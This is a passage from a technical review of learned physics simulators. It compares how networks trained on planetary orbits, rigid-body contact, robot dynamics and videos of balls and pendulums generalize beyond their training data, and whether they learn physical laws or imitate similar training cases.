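Over three training runs, the mean squared position error fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². Christou and colleagues later added two runs, and a control in which the second output reported a quantity that is not conserved, based on the planet's motion towards or away from the star:

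| Training run | Positions only | With angular momentum | With the non-conserved quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 9.22 |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.14 | 2.02 |
| Median | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The first run accounts for 98 percent of the original gain. In the other two original runs, the average error fell only from 0.13 to 0.11. Angular momentum helped in all five runs, but it seems mostly to have prevented an occasional very bad run. The benefit may not come from conservation, since the non-conserved quantity did better than angular momentum in two of the five runs.

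### Better positions without better conservation

Christou and colleagues also varied the network's geometry. The "relative" version predicts changes in the planet's position relative to the star. The "pairwise" version adds a small network that proposes the next displacement from the distance and relative motion between the bodies. Some versions also had what can be called temporal training, an extra task of predicting how the network's activations for a planet change from one frame to the next. Averages over three runs were as follows:

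| Version | Position error (AU²) | Angular-momentum drift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Plain, with angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative, with temporal training | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise | 0.063 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise, with temporal training | 0.14 | 0.53 |

The pairwise version had the lowest position error but more drift than the relative version. Temporal training reduced the relative version's position error but increased its drift. In the pairwise version, it increased position error and reduced drift.

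The conflict was much larger in another experiment, where the researchers gave the network the velocities and masses for the observed frames. Training on angular momentum still reduced the average position error, from 0.23 to 0.14 AU², but the drift in angular momentum rose from 0.66 to 15.1 and the drift in energy rose about 160-fold.

Part of the drift in all these results probably comes from rounding positions to bins rather than from the predicted motion. The researchers estimate velocities from differences between predicted positions, and each bin is 0.014 AU wide. At the shorter sampling interval, a shift of one bin changes the estimated speed by about 0.38 AU per year, while a planet on the typical orbit moves at only 0.16 AU per year. Even if a forecast were perfect before rounding, the planet's angular momentum would appear to rise and fall. Modest differences in the table's last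 column therefore mean little, but binning alone does not explain a 23-fold increase between two networks that use the same bins.

### Stretched orbits, longer forecasts and mirror images

For the changed orbits, Christou and colleagues used their paired test sets, with forecasts of 64 frames unless stated otherwise. The position errors, in AU², are averages over three training runs:

| Test set | Relative | Relative, temporal | Pairwise | Pairwise, temporal |
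|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Eccentricity 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Eccentricity 0.75 | 1.63 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 1.34 |
| 400 frames | 16.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 15.4 |
| Higher mass | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Lower mass | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Four planets | 104 | 104 | 50,222 | 64,140 |
| Four planets, order reversed | 111 | 102 | 52,268 | 71,079 |

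Both eccentricities lie within the training range, so these rows measure performance on less common orbits rather than extrapolation. Only about one training orbit in seven had an eccentricity of 0.45 or higher. The 400-frame test also stays within the length of the training sequences, although the network must rely on its own predictions for much longer in that test.

The relative version with temporal training had the lowest error in most rows, but its advantage over the plain relative version shrank from a factor of nearly three on unchanged orbits to about two at eccentricity 0.75, so it was not especially robust to stretched orbits. The benefit may also be unreliable. The researchers later chose the strength of temporal training using validation data from one training run and checked it on four others. In those four runs, the average error on ordinary orbits was 0.24 AU² with temporal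 training and 0.13 AU² without it.

A mirror-image test gives clearer evidence that these networks had not learned the law. Gravity works the same way under reflection, so a mechanistic model should forecast a reflected orbit as well as the original. Reflection raised the relative version's error from 0.20 to 1.34 AU² and the pairwise version's from 0.063 to 1.71 AU². Rotating the system by 45 degrees had a much smaller effect. Reflection probably had the larger effect because all or nearly all of the training planets orbited their stars in the same direction, which would put the reflected orbits outside the training support.

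Christou and colleagues also added a second planet that exerts no force on the first. The first planet's true orbit stays the same, but the relative version's error for it rose from 0.66 to 5.04 AU². Predicting that the planet does not move gives an error of 5.08, so the network had lost almost all its forecasting ability. The pairwise version's error rose from 0.62 to 12,795. Applying the network to each star-planet pair separately removes the problem, but the person running it has to know that the planets do not interact. The networks had trained on one planet at a time, so the unfamiliar input format may account for much of the failure.

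### Force directions on changed orbits

The force experiment in the last section had a second part. After fine-tuning on the solar system's eight orbits, Christou and colleagues kept the networks fixed and changed the orbits. The scores are the average cosine between predicted and true force directions:

| Orbits | Plain | Relative, temporal |
|---|---|---|
| As in fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.544 |
| Eccentricity 0.45 | 0.308 | 0.508 |
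| Star twice as heavy | 0.271 | 0.413 |

The relative version with temporal training kept most of its advantage. It was still far from the law, since a cosine of 0.413 corresponds to an error of about 66 degrees if the error is the same everywhere. Doubling the star's mass is also a limited test of gravity, because it changes the planet's speed but not the direction of the force at a given position. The unmodified star, at one solar mass, was already about 100 times heavier than any in pretraining, so planets on familiar orbits moved about ten times faster.

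Direction scores can make a model look better than it is. In a separate check on one stretched orbit, Christou and colleagues took networks that had trained on forces and replaced their predictions with a single fixed direction. The cosine rose slightly, from 0.373 to 0.388. Errors in the size of the force were also a problem. On an error measure where predicting no force scores 1, the relative version with temporal training averaged 19.6 across the fine-tuning orbits and the plain version averaged 112. When the researchers pooled all the orbits, which gives more weight to strong forces, the plain version did better, at 0.45 against 0.66.

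Learning to output forces did not reliably improve forecasts either. Networks trained to output the force during pretraining had an average position error of 4.88 AU² over three runs, compared with 1.08 AU² for the plain version, though errors varied enormously between runs for both. The relative and pairwise networks made good forecasts even though a linear probe, without any fine-tuning, predicted the planets' acceleration from them barely better than a guess of zero.

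### Pendulums filmed from the side

In the same work, Christou and colleagues trained networks on small images of pendulums and springs. A baseline network predicted compressed descriptions of future images. The alternative estimated position and velocity from the first two images, then computed the rest of the motion from a learned energy function. Over 20 seconds, the typical error in a simple pendulum's angle was 0.88 radians for the baseline and 0.22 for the alternative. Most of the gain came from stepping the state forward with learned accelerations, since a version that learned accelerations directly, without an energy function, had an error of 0.25 radians.

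The advantage disappeared under several changes. With gravity 1.5 times stronger, the errors were 0.87 for the baseline and 0.91 for the alternative. Recolouring the pendulum's bob alone raised the alternative's error to 0.90. If the test swings span the training range, predicting that the pendulum hangs motionless would give a lower error, roughly 0.6, because predicting a swing that is out of step with the real one can produce a larger error than predicting no motion.

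Stronger gravity cannot be detected from two images, so that failure does not necessarily mean the network had learned the wrong law. Christou and colleagues tested this by leaving the network unchanged and fitting a single factor that scales its accelerations to 32 frames of motion with weaker or stronger gravity. This reduced the forecast error from 0.72 to 0.001 radians when the true angles and velocities were given, but only from 0.75 to 0.62 radians when they were estimated from the images. The learned accelerations needed only rescaling, and most of the remaining error came from estimating the pendulum's state from images.

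## Rigid bodies in contact

Planets and pendulums move smoothly, because the forces on them change little from one moment to the next. A hard ball that hits a hard floor reverses its velocity in far less time than a simulator's usual step of several milliseconds. The simulator therefore has to produce a jump:

v(after) = −e · v(before)

Here v is the vertical velocity, and e is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for bouncier impacts. The rule does not apply when the ball is even slightly above the floor, because the ball is still in free fall.

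A tiny difference in initial conditions can decide whether two bodies touch. Suppose a ball of radius 5 cm moves towards a fixed ball of the same size. If the path of its centre would pass 10.01 cm from the fixed ball's centre, the balls miss. At 9.99 cm they touch, and without friction or energy loss the moving ball changes direction by 5 degrees. At 9.9 cm it changes direction by 16 degrees. Corners can make the motion even more sensitive. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) give the example of a block that lands on one corner. If its centre of mass is slightly to the left of the corner, the block soon ends up in a very different state than if it is slightly to the right.

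Solid bodies also cannot overlap, so a predicted position can be impossible whatever its energy.

### A ball falling on a floor

A standard network computes a continuous function of its input. It can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, and training tends to favour gentle ones. Suppose a learned simulator has in effect replaced the impact with a spring. Below a height s, the spring accelerates the ball upwards by k(s − z), where z is the height of the ball's lowest point and k is 40,000 per second squared. A ball that reaches the spring at speed v stops after a distance of v/√k, which is 1 cm at 2 m/s. (Gravity adds about a quarter of a millimetre, which the table leaves out.)

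| Speed on reaching the spring | Spring starts at the floor | Spring starts 1 cm above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | sinks 0.5 cm into the floor | turns back 0.5 cm above the floor |
| 2 m/s | sinks 1 cm into the floor | turns back at the floor |
| 4 m/s | sinks 2 cm into the floor | sinks 1 cm into the floor |

The ball needs some distance to stop, either above the floor or inside it. If all the training impacts were between 1 and 2 m/s, the raised spring would keep every training ball out of the floor, and penetration would first appear in faster collisions outside the training range. Comparing the ball's energy before and after the bounce would not reveal the early stop or the penetration, because the spring returns each ball at the speed it arrived.

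Average error is also a poor guide, because it can be low even for a simulator that has learned free fall perfectly but has no floor. In one example, a ball bounces to 20 cm without losing energy, and a test compares predicted and true heights about 100 times per bounce, starting each prediction from the true state. Only one step in a hundred contains an impact, and on that step the predicted ball is at most 1.6 cm too low. The root-mean-square error over all steps is 0.9 mm, and the predictions explain 99.98 percent of the variation in height. Yet in a rollout, the ball falls through the floor at the first bounce and keeps falling. The failure is clearer in the velocity error, which is 4 m/s on the impact step, but the most direct check is to measure the deepest overlap between bodies anywhere in the rollout.

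A check for penetration needs a tolerance, as the energy checks do, because many conventional simulators also treat contact as a stiff spring, which allows some overlap between bodies. When Parmar and colleagues ran MuJoCo, a common robotics simulator, at close to its default stiffness, a 10 cm die sank 12 mm into the ground. A network that reproduced those data exactly would let the die sink by the same amount.

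Overlap can also cause a simulator to throw bodies apart. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a stress test of PhysX, a hand-written physics engine, with a 10-gram can inside a basket. The can started at rest in 300 different poses, nearly all of which overlapped the basket by at least 5 mm. In 91 percent of them, the engine threw the can out at about 8.8 m/s, fast enough to rise almost 4 metres. A learned simulator has a similar problem once it lets two bodies overlap more deeply than they did in its training data, because it must then extrapolate to predict the next step.

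### The dispute over stiff contact

Parmar and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of stiffness on learning. In MuJoCo, the depth r to which a body sinks into the ground approximately follows

d²r/dt² = −b·dr/dt − k·r

where k is the stiffness and b the damping. They simulated 10,000 training rolls of a die at each of three stiffnesses and tuned a network separately for each. To imitate camera measurements, they added errors of about a millimetre and a degree.

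| Die | Stiffness k | Average deepest penetration | One-step velocity error of MuJoCo itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 100 | 40 mm | 0.003 |
| Medium | 300 | 26 mm | 0.011 |
| Hard | 2,500 | 12 mm | 0.084 |

The last column gives MuJoCo's mean squared error when started from the noisy measurements, and it shows that a stiff impact is harder to predict even with the right law. The networks did worse than MuJoCo, especially on the hard die. With plenty of data, the amount by which their training error exceeded MuJoCo's was nearly ten times as large for the hard die as for the soft one. On predictions of 50 steps, about a third of a second, hard-die networks trained on 5,000 rolls had larger errors than soft-die networks trained on 50. MuJoCo's errors on these predictions were at most a tenth of the networks', so measurement noise cannot explain the gap.

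Every roll started from the same range of positions and velocities, so no test condition was outside the training support. The networks fitted stiff contact poorly even where they had data. Parmar and colleagues concluded that stiffness badly degrades learning, which is a weaker claim than that networks cannot learn contact.

Parmar and colleagues found that networks given 16 past states predicted single steps better than networks given only the current state, but their rollouts were worse on the hard die. They speculate that networks with a history use a heuristic of extending the recent trend in velocity, which works well until an object hits the ground.

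In *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, Allen, Lopez Guevara and colleagues (2023) tested a claim they describe as common, that deep networks need a dedicated contact module to model rigid bodies accurately. Their real data came from *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020), which recorded 570 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden surface, using three cameras at 148 frames per second. The impacts were shorter than the time between frames. A general-purpose graph network with no contact-specific assumptions, trained on only 8 to 16 tosses, predicted the cube's motion more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators. All the tosses used the same cube and surface, so the experiment tested learning from little data and did not test predictions outside the range of the training data.

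The two results are compatible. Parmar and colleagues did not test graph networks, and the difference in input may matter a great deal. Their networks received the die's position and orientation as a single list of numbers and had to learn to compute the positions of its corners. A follow-up paper, *Learning rigid dynamics with face interaction graph networks* (Allen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2022), says that the graph network represents the cube as a set of points and includes each point's distance from the floor in its input. An impact is much easier to learn as a function of that distance.

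A later comparison on the same tosses suggests that built-in contact structure still helps. Xu, Heiden and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Robot Dynamics*, tested several simulators on 85 held-out tosses:

| Simulator | Average position error | Average orientation error |
|---|---|---|
| Warp, a conventional simulator tuned by hand | 3.6 cm | 0.383 radians |
| Graph network | 3.2 cm | not measured |
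| Neural Robot Dynamics, real tosses only | 2.3 cm | 0.276 radians |
| Neural Robot Dynamics, simulated tosses first | 1.8 cm | 0.266 radians |
| *ContactNets* | 1.7 cm | 0.242 radians |

*ContactNets* learns the cube's shape and friction but uses physical equations to compute the response to contact. The graph network's result is the least certain because its training code was unavailable. Xu, Heiden and colleagues therefore used the released version and could not retrain it on the 400 tosses they used for their own model. The tests of all five simulators used the same cube and surface as the training tosses.

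### Finding contact between faces

Contact between a single cube and a flat floor is easy to detect because a corner always touches as soon as any other part does. Contact between two cubes is harder to detect because a corner of one can hit the middle of a face of the other. Graph networks usually represent an object as a mesh of triangles and link two objects only when their mesh points come within a set distance. If the cubes have sides of length 1, the middle of a face is 0.71 from the nearest corner. With a linking distance of 0.1, no link forms, so the network can't detect the collision and the cubes pass into each other. Allen, Rubanova and colleagues saw this happen often. Raising the linking distance to 1.5 fixed the problem but created so many links that the network needed far more computation.

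Their face interaction graph network looks for contact between triangles instead:

1. A search finds every pair of triangles from different objects that lie within the linking distance and calculates the closest points on the two triangles, which can be anywhere on them.
2. The network receives the displacement between the closest points, the positions of the triangles' corners relative to those points, and the directions in which the triangles face.
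3. It computes messages to the corners, and a central node in each object passes information quickly from one side to the other.
4. After ten rounds of messages, it outputs an acceleration for every mesh point. A final calculation finds the rotation and shift that best match the moved points, so the object keeps its shape.

Nothing here forbids overlap. The search tells the network where two surfaces are close, and the network has to learn the response from examples.

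In the main generalization test, the researchers trained the network on scenes of 3 to 10 cubes, cylinders and spheres tossed onto a floor, then tested it on shapes outside the training support, such as teapots, gears and knotted rings, with up to about a thousand mesh points each. Over 50 steps, its errors in position and orientation were two to four times lower than those of networks that link points or particles. Its position error was lower than theirs even when they were trained directly on the complex shapes. In a second test, with training on those complex shapes and testing on another set of unseen objects, the network had a similar advantage.

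These results are good but cover only one kind of novelty. A teapot is new as a whole, but where it touches a gear, the network still receives two nearby triangles, much as it did with cubes. The tests did not isolate the effects of faster throws or heavier objects, which would have changed the impacts themselves. The network also outperformed three analytical models on real objects that a robot pushed across a table, after training on only 128 pushes. However, the test pushes came from the same collection of 11 objects and 4 surfaces.

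Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, trained a similar network with even less real data. They used recordings of three collisions between two cubes to calibrate MuJoCo's contact settings, then generated 3,000 simulated collisions for training. On 14 new real collisions, the network was about as accurate as the calibrated MuJoCo and more accurate than a version trained on 3,000 rotated copies of the recordings. The new collisions started from positions and orientations not in the recordings, but the simulated data also varied the starting states, so these starts were probably inside the training support. They also show one rollout of a cube striking ten others, which closely follows MuJoCo. However, the training scenes also varied the number of objects, and a single example is weak evidence of how reliably the network handles so many cubes.

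*RiCo* also models contact locally, and its experiments include other collections of objects and real scenes. It covers only rigid bodies without motors. All these simulators receive exact shapes and positions, whereas one trained on video must also infer from pixels whether two bodies touch.

### A simulator that moves with the robot

A walking robot can leave the range of the training data just by walking far enough. Contact and gravity work the same way 50 metres from the starting point, but a network that receives the robot's position in world coordinates gets a value that never occurred in training. Many neural simulators also fail in new surroundings because their only inputs are the robot's state and commands. The floor's position can only be stored in the network's weights, so if someone raises or tilts the floor, the network still predicts contact where the floor used to be.

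Xu, Heiden and colleagues addressed both problems with Neural Robot Dynamics, a transformer trained separately for each robot. They kept the collision detection of a conventional simulator and replaced only the part that computes the resulting motion. For each of a set of points on the robot, the network receives the nearest point on the surroundings, the distance to it and the direction the surface faces. It also receives the joint angles, velocities and torques. They expressed all of these inputs relative to the robot's body, so the body's position is always zero and its orientation never changes. The direction of gravity is a separate input, because otherwise the network could not distinguish an upright robot from one on its side. The output is the change in state over the next step, also relative to the body.

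The researchers trained each network on 100,000 trajectories of random motion, each 100 steps long. They then used it to train control policies, programs that choose the robot's actions to earn a reward, and ran the finished policies in both the learned and the conventional simulator. For a four-legged robot called ANYmal, walking for up to 1,000 steps, the average rewards in the two simulators differed by less than 0.1 percent. For Ant, a simpler four-legged robot, the learned simulator overestimated the reward by 4 percent for running and by 17 percent for spinning as fast as possible. The gap may be larger for Ant because training a policy inside a simulator favours motions whose reward that simulator overestimates.

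In the running and walking tasks, the robots were the same as in training, but their positions lay far outside the training range and the rollouts were up to ten times as long as the training trajectories. According to Xu, Heiden and colleagues, the tasks also led to kinds of motion that the random training data never covered. Similar rewards are a fairly coarse measure of accuracy, since two different motions can earn the same reward, but a direct comparison of positions was also encouraging. When Ant moved without motor torque for 500 steps, the average position error was 5.7 cm for a body 1.2 metres wide.

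The researchers tested the effect of the coordinates by training a version with world coordinates. It failed completely on the running Ant. On a double pendulum swinging freely from a fixed point, it did as well as the robot-centred version, because the pendulum never left the region covered in training. This is good evidence that the failure came from the robot's location and not from a general weakness of the network.

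The robot-centred version does not need to extrapolate to distant positions, because a robot far away produces the same input as one at the starting point. This works only for changes that the designers know to be irrelevant, in this case moving the robot or turning it about a vertical axis. A harder landing would still produce unfamiliar input.

Xu, Heiden and colleagues placed the ground under a double pendulum in six positions, and the average joint errors over 100 steps were at most 0.056 radians, or about 3 degrees. This is limited evidence of out-of-distribution accuracy because they had also varied the ground's height and tilt during training, so the six positions may all have been within the range covered by the training data.

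### Unfamiliar tools and actions

Contact is harder to avoid when a robot has to push one object into another. In *Learning Contact Dynamics for Control with Action-conditioned Face Interaction Graph Networks*, Yi, Hertzberg and Atzmueller (2025) extended the face-based network to also take the force and torque applied to a tool as input and predict the readings of a force sensor on the tool. They trained it in simulation on random movements of triangular, square and hexagonal tools among box-shaped obstacles. A controller then used the network to plan how to insert a tool into a matching slot with 5 mm of clearance.

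The test included a circular tool and a square slot, which the researchers had left out of training. The controller inserted the circular tool in 7 of 10 trials. Its success rate over all four tools was also 70 percent, compared with 85 percent for the same controller using a version of MuJoCo. The new shape caused no visible drop, but with only ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The controller also replanned every five steps from the tool's actual position, which prevents prediction errors from building up as they do in a long rollout.

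The planned movements differed from the random ones in training, so the test changed the actions as well as the shapes. Adding planned movements to the training data helped only slightly, which suggests that the network already handled them.

On a real robot, the network's typical position error over 100 steps was 3.2 mm, compared with 8.1 mm for a tuned MuJoCo model. Both tools in that test had appeared in the training data, and the movements were random, as in training. Yi and colleagues also show one trajectory from a hand-written insertion program, whose movements differed from those in training. The network followed that trajectory closely, but they report no overall error for the program's movements.

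## Simulators trained on video: imitation of training cases and learned laws

Simulators trained on video have to infer the state from pixels. Two controlled studies of such simulators reached very different conclusions. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) found that its models imitated similar training videos and failed outside the training range. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of its models reproduced a pendulum's law of motion, including an effect that barely shows in the training videos.

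### Balls outside the training range

Kang and colleagues used a two-dimensional physics engine to make videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on without losing energy, and a ball falling along a parabola. Each video has 32 frames and covers 3.2 seconds in a world 10 units wide. They trained diffusion models from scratch, with 22 to 310 million weights. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to determine the ball's speed, and generated the rest of the clip all at once.

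The test videos went outside the training range in speed, size or both:

| | Training range | Tests outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (units per second) | 1 to 4 | 0 to 0.8 and 4.5 to 6 |
| Radius (units) | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 and 1.5 to 2 |

Motion at constant speed follows about the simplest law there is. A correct model only has to shift the ball by the same distance in every frame. The average errors in speed on this task were as follows, with 3 million training videos for the models trained from scratch:

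| Model | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| None (speed measured from the true videos) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 90 million weights, from scratch | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| 310 million weights, from scratch | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |

The larger model was almost as accurate as the measurement allows inside the range, but its error was about 35 times larger outside it. Increasing the training set from 30,000 to 300,000 videos lowered the middle-sized model's error outside the range from 0.433 to 0.328, but increasing it to 3 million raised the error to 0.358. All the extra videos came from the same range of speeds and sizes. A still larger model, with 456 million weights, did no better. Collisions and falling balls showed the same contrast between error inside and outside the range.

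### Imitation of similar cases

Kang and colleagues trained some models on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, leaving a gap between them, to find out what the models did instead of following the law. When the first frames showed a ball moving at a speed in the gap, the models tended to speed it up or slow it down towards one of the trained ranges. No force acts on the ball, so this motion is physically impossible. With a narrower gap, the models mostly kept the correct speed. In collisions, errors were similarly small for combinations of speeds surrounded by training data and large for combinations outside it.

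Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalization, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. In another test, they trained models on speeds of 2.5 to 4 and tested them on speeds of 1 to 2.5. A model that had seen only balls moving right made the slow balls too fast. A second model, also trained on mirrored videos, occasionally made a slow ball reverse direction just after the given frames.

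The turning ball is good evidence against a learned law, but it doesn't fit the idea that the model literally copies the closest example, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. The model seems to have drawn on several roughly similar cases.

The size of the errors also suggests that imitation was only partial. If the test speeds were spread evenly over their ranges, a model that always returned the nearest training speed would have an average error of about 0.6 to 0.7 on the constant-speed tests. The models trained from scratch had errors of 0.33 to 0.43, so on average their speeds were closer to the ball's true speed than the nearest training speed was.

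The clearest sign that a model relies on a heuristic is that its predicted motion depends on features that should not affect motion, such as colour. Kang and colleagues trained a model on fast blue balls and slow red ones, then showed it slow blue balls. The model generated video in which the balls stayed blue but sped up. When every ball was red, so that colour did not indicate speed, the model kept the correct speed even at the extremes of speed.

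They tested other pairs of features in the same way. In all 1,400 tests, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls. Across all the pairs, the models preserved colour most strongly, then size, then velocity, and shape least. The preference for size over velocity was slight, because the models handled most new combinations of the two correctly.

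The order probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball alters all of its pixels, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. When Kang and colleagues used a ball and a ring, which differ in many more pixels than a ball and a square, a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. The order therefore seems to depend on the images used.

Imitation can still be useful when training covers enough combinations. In one test, models generated videos of several objects falling and colliding, in combinations that were not in the training set. Human judges found violations of physics in 67 percent of the videos when the model had trained on 6 combinations, and in 10 percent when it had trained on 60, though the larger training set also contained ten times as many videos.

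### A hanging object shaken from its support

Li and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained image-to-video models on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small added components. The training loss only compares compressed versions of the generated and true videos, and has no term for energy, force or any other physical quantity.

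Each model receives a first frame, a video of the moving support with the lamp hidden, and the support's position 120 times per second. It generates 12 seconds of video in two-second windows. After the first window, its input also includes the last two seconds of its own output, so the result is a rollout.

The object and its rod swing as one rigid body, and their angle θ from the vertical follows

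d²θ/dt² + 2ζω·dθ/dt + ω²·sin θ = −(1/L)·(d²u/dt²)·cos θ

where u is the horizontal position of the support and L is the length of a simple pendulum with the same period. The natural frequency ω equals √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and ζ = 0.005 sets a very light damping. On the left, the second term slows the swing and the third pulls the object back towards the vertical. The right-hand side is the effect of the accelerating support.

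A model can predict position accurately without having learned this equation, because most of the motion is a small, simple swing. Li and colleagues therefore tested three effects that each require a more complete version of the equation.

**Resonance.** For small swings, the response depends on how the period of the shaking compares with the pendulum's own period, which is about 2 seconds for a length L = 1 metre. If the support moves back and forth once every 8 seconds, the weight moves almost exactly with it. If the support does so every 2 seconds, the pendulum resonates and its swing grows with each cycle. If the support does so every second, the weight moves in the opposite direction and only a third as far. All six models reproduced this pattern, and their response at resonance was within 6 percent of the true one.

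**The arc of a rigid rod.** The support moves only sideways, so any vertical motion comes from the rod, which keeps the object on a circle. At a distance D from the pivot and a sideways displacement x from the support, the object rises by

z = D − √(D² − x²)

With a 1-metre rod, a swing of 30 degrees takes the object 50 cm to the side and 13 cm up, and it rises at both ends of each swing. Five of the six models kept the object close to the arc, but SANA-Video 2.0 did not. For swings of 10 to 30 degrees, its object deviated from the arc 64 percent as much as an object that never rises would.

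**A period that lengthens with amplitude.** In a wide swing, the pull back towards the vertical is weaker than the small-angle approximation predicts, because sin θ is less than θ. The period is

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians. With the higher-order terms included, the period at 60 degrees is 7.1 percent longer than at 10 degrees. Over 12 seconds, a 1-metre pendulum released at 60 degrees completes about 5.6 swings instead of 6.

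For this test, Li and colleagues showed the models two seconds of a true swing that ended at the release angle, then let the object go without any shaking. Five of the six models passed, which required only that the predicted period be closer to the true one than to that of a pendulum whose period never changes. The five models' median results ranged from 60 to 132 percent of the true lengthening, so they reproduced the lengthening but not always by the right amount.

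When the researchers replaced the two seconds of motion given to the models with an artificial swing whose period ignored amplitude, the lengthening of the predicted period fell only slightly, so the models were not simply copying the period from that history. The lengthening effect accounts for only 0.74 percent of the squared displacement in training. About 1 percent of the two-second training windows contained swings beyond 45 degrees, so the test conditions were rare in training but not entirely new.

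Two further tests bear more directly on imitation. In the first, Li and colleagues took 24 unseen cases and halved, switched or stopped the shaking after 6 seconds, which gave 63 altered versions that matched the originals up to that point. They compared the change in the predicted motion with the change in the true motion. Wan2.2, which had the smallest position error of the six models, predicted the change accurately in 60 of the 63 versions. One of the other models did so in all 63, and SANA in only 27. No training record contained edits like these, so a model could not have succeeded by replaying a training video.

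The second test used pendulum lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. The researchers fitted the equation of motion to each predicted swing to find the length it implied. If a model imitated the nearest training case, that length would be 14 to 17 percent off. Wan2.2's median error was at most 6.3 percent. Its implied lengths all fell outside the training range on the correct side, as did those of two other models.

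### A missing law or a wrong state

The results changed sharply when Li and colleagues replaced the two seconds of history with a single frame of an object tilted at 45 or 60 degrees. Only Wan2.2 still reproduced the lengthening period, in three of four sets of random samples. HunyuanVideo-1.5, which came second in position error, left the object motionless at its starting angle in all 40 releases from 60 degrees. When given two seconds of swinging that ended in the same pose, the model produced the correct motion.

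Li and colleagues explain this by separating three abilities that a single error score combines. A model has to reproduce the law, infer the current state from the images, and carry that state forward from one window to the next. Failing at any one of these produces a wrong video.

The object may freeze because the model fails to infer its state. Every training video began with the object at rest, near the bottom of its swing. A model that treats the position in the first frame as the resting position will leave a tilted object where it is. Given frames that show the object moving, the model can infer the angle and speed, and the law it has learned then produces a swing. Consistent with this, all six models produced a swing almost every time the object was released from 10 or 20 degrees, close to the resting pose.

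This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Two seconds of history reveal the state, but they also make the input more like later training windows, which may help in other ways. A user who supplies only a photograph still gets impossible motion. The experiment shows that HunyuanVideo-1.5 can produce the right motion under some conditions, so the frozen object alone is not evidence that the model hasn't learned the law.

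Errors in carrying the state forward can also hide a law that a model has learned. When the researchers replaced each model's own output with the true motion as history, the sideways error after the first two seconds fell by 61 to 76 percent. Most of the error in the later windows had therefore come from earlier ones, as in the rollouts described above. Wan2.2 generates two seconds at a time. When the researchers kept only part of each window before starting the next, the swing died away up to twice as fast, but the model still passed the test of the lengthening period.

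One failure probably involved the law itself. Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan2.2 on videos of the hanging object, a double pendulum, and a block that rocks on a shaking floor. A real block loses speed abruptly each time it strikes the floor. The model predicted only 31 percent of the true loss, and still less than half when given the true history. Sudden changes at contact are hard for learned simulators in general, and here they also take up very little of each video.

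### Why both results can hold

Pretraining is the most obvious difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues tested its effect by training two models on the same pendulum videos without a pretrained video generator. On cases similar to the training data, these models had about half the error of Wan2.2, and they passed the test of the lengthening period when given two seconds of history. Outside those conditions they did much worse. Their implied lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, compared with all 36 for Wan2.2. When three objects hung from the ceiling, the models merged them into one in the centre, where the object in every training video had been. Pretraining therefore seems to have mattered less for learning the law than for applying it in new scenes. *PISA Experiments* (2025) also found that pretraining helped a video model fine-tuned on falling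 objects.

Pretraining alone is not enough. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, its error outside the training range was more than twice that of their own models. It was also less accurate inside the range, and they attribute both results to the difference between internet videos and plain moving shapes. Li and colleagues used newer models and kept the original weights fixed, which may have preserved more of what the models learned in pretraining.

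The models also received different information. Kang and colleagues' models were given three frames, or 0.2 seconds of motion, and had to predict the next 29. The pendulum models were shown the support throughout and usually had two seconds of history. With only one frame, most of them failed at large angles, so the two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. But extra information does not always help, since errors outside the range rose when Kang and colleagues also supplied the initial state of a collision as numbers or text.

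The kind of motion probably also matters. A ball in uniform motion keeps one speed for the whole clip, so a training set of balls that start at speeds of 1 to 4 contains no slower or faster motion. A swinging object passes through every speed from zero to its maximum twice per swing, and irregular shaking produces many combinations of angle and speed. The pendulum videos therefore cover far more of the possible states. This fits Norton and colleagues' finding that widely spread starting states matter more than the number of trajectories.

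Chains of collisions are harder still to simulate. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026), models that generated all frames together were less accurate on longer videos of five colliding balls, but not on equally long videos of a single ball. Generating the frames in order helped, probably because each collision depends on the one before. The pendulum models generate their windows in order, and their task involves no chain of collisions.

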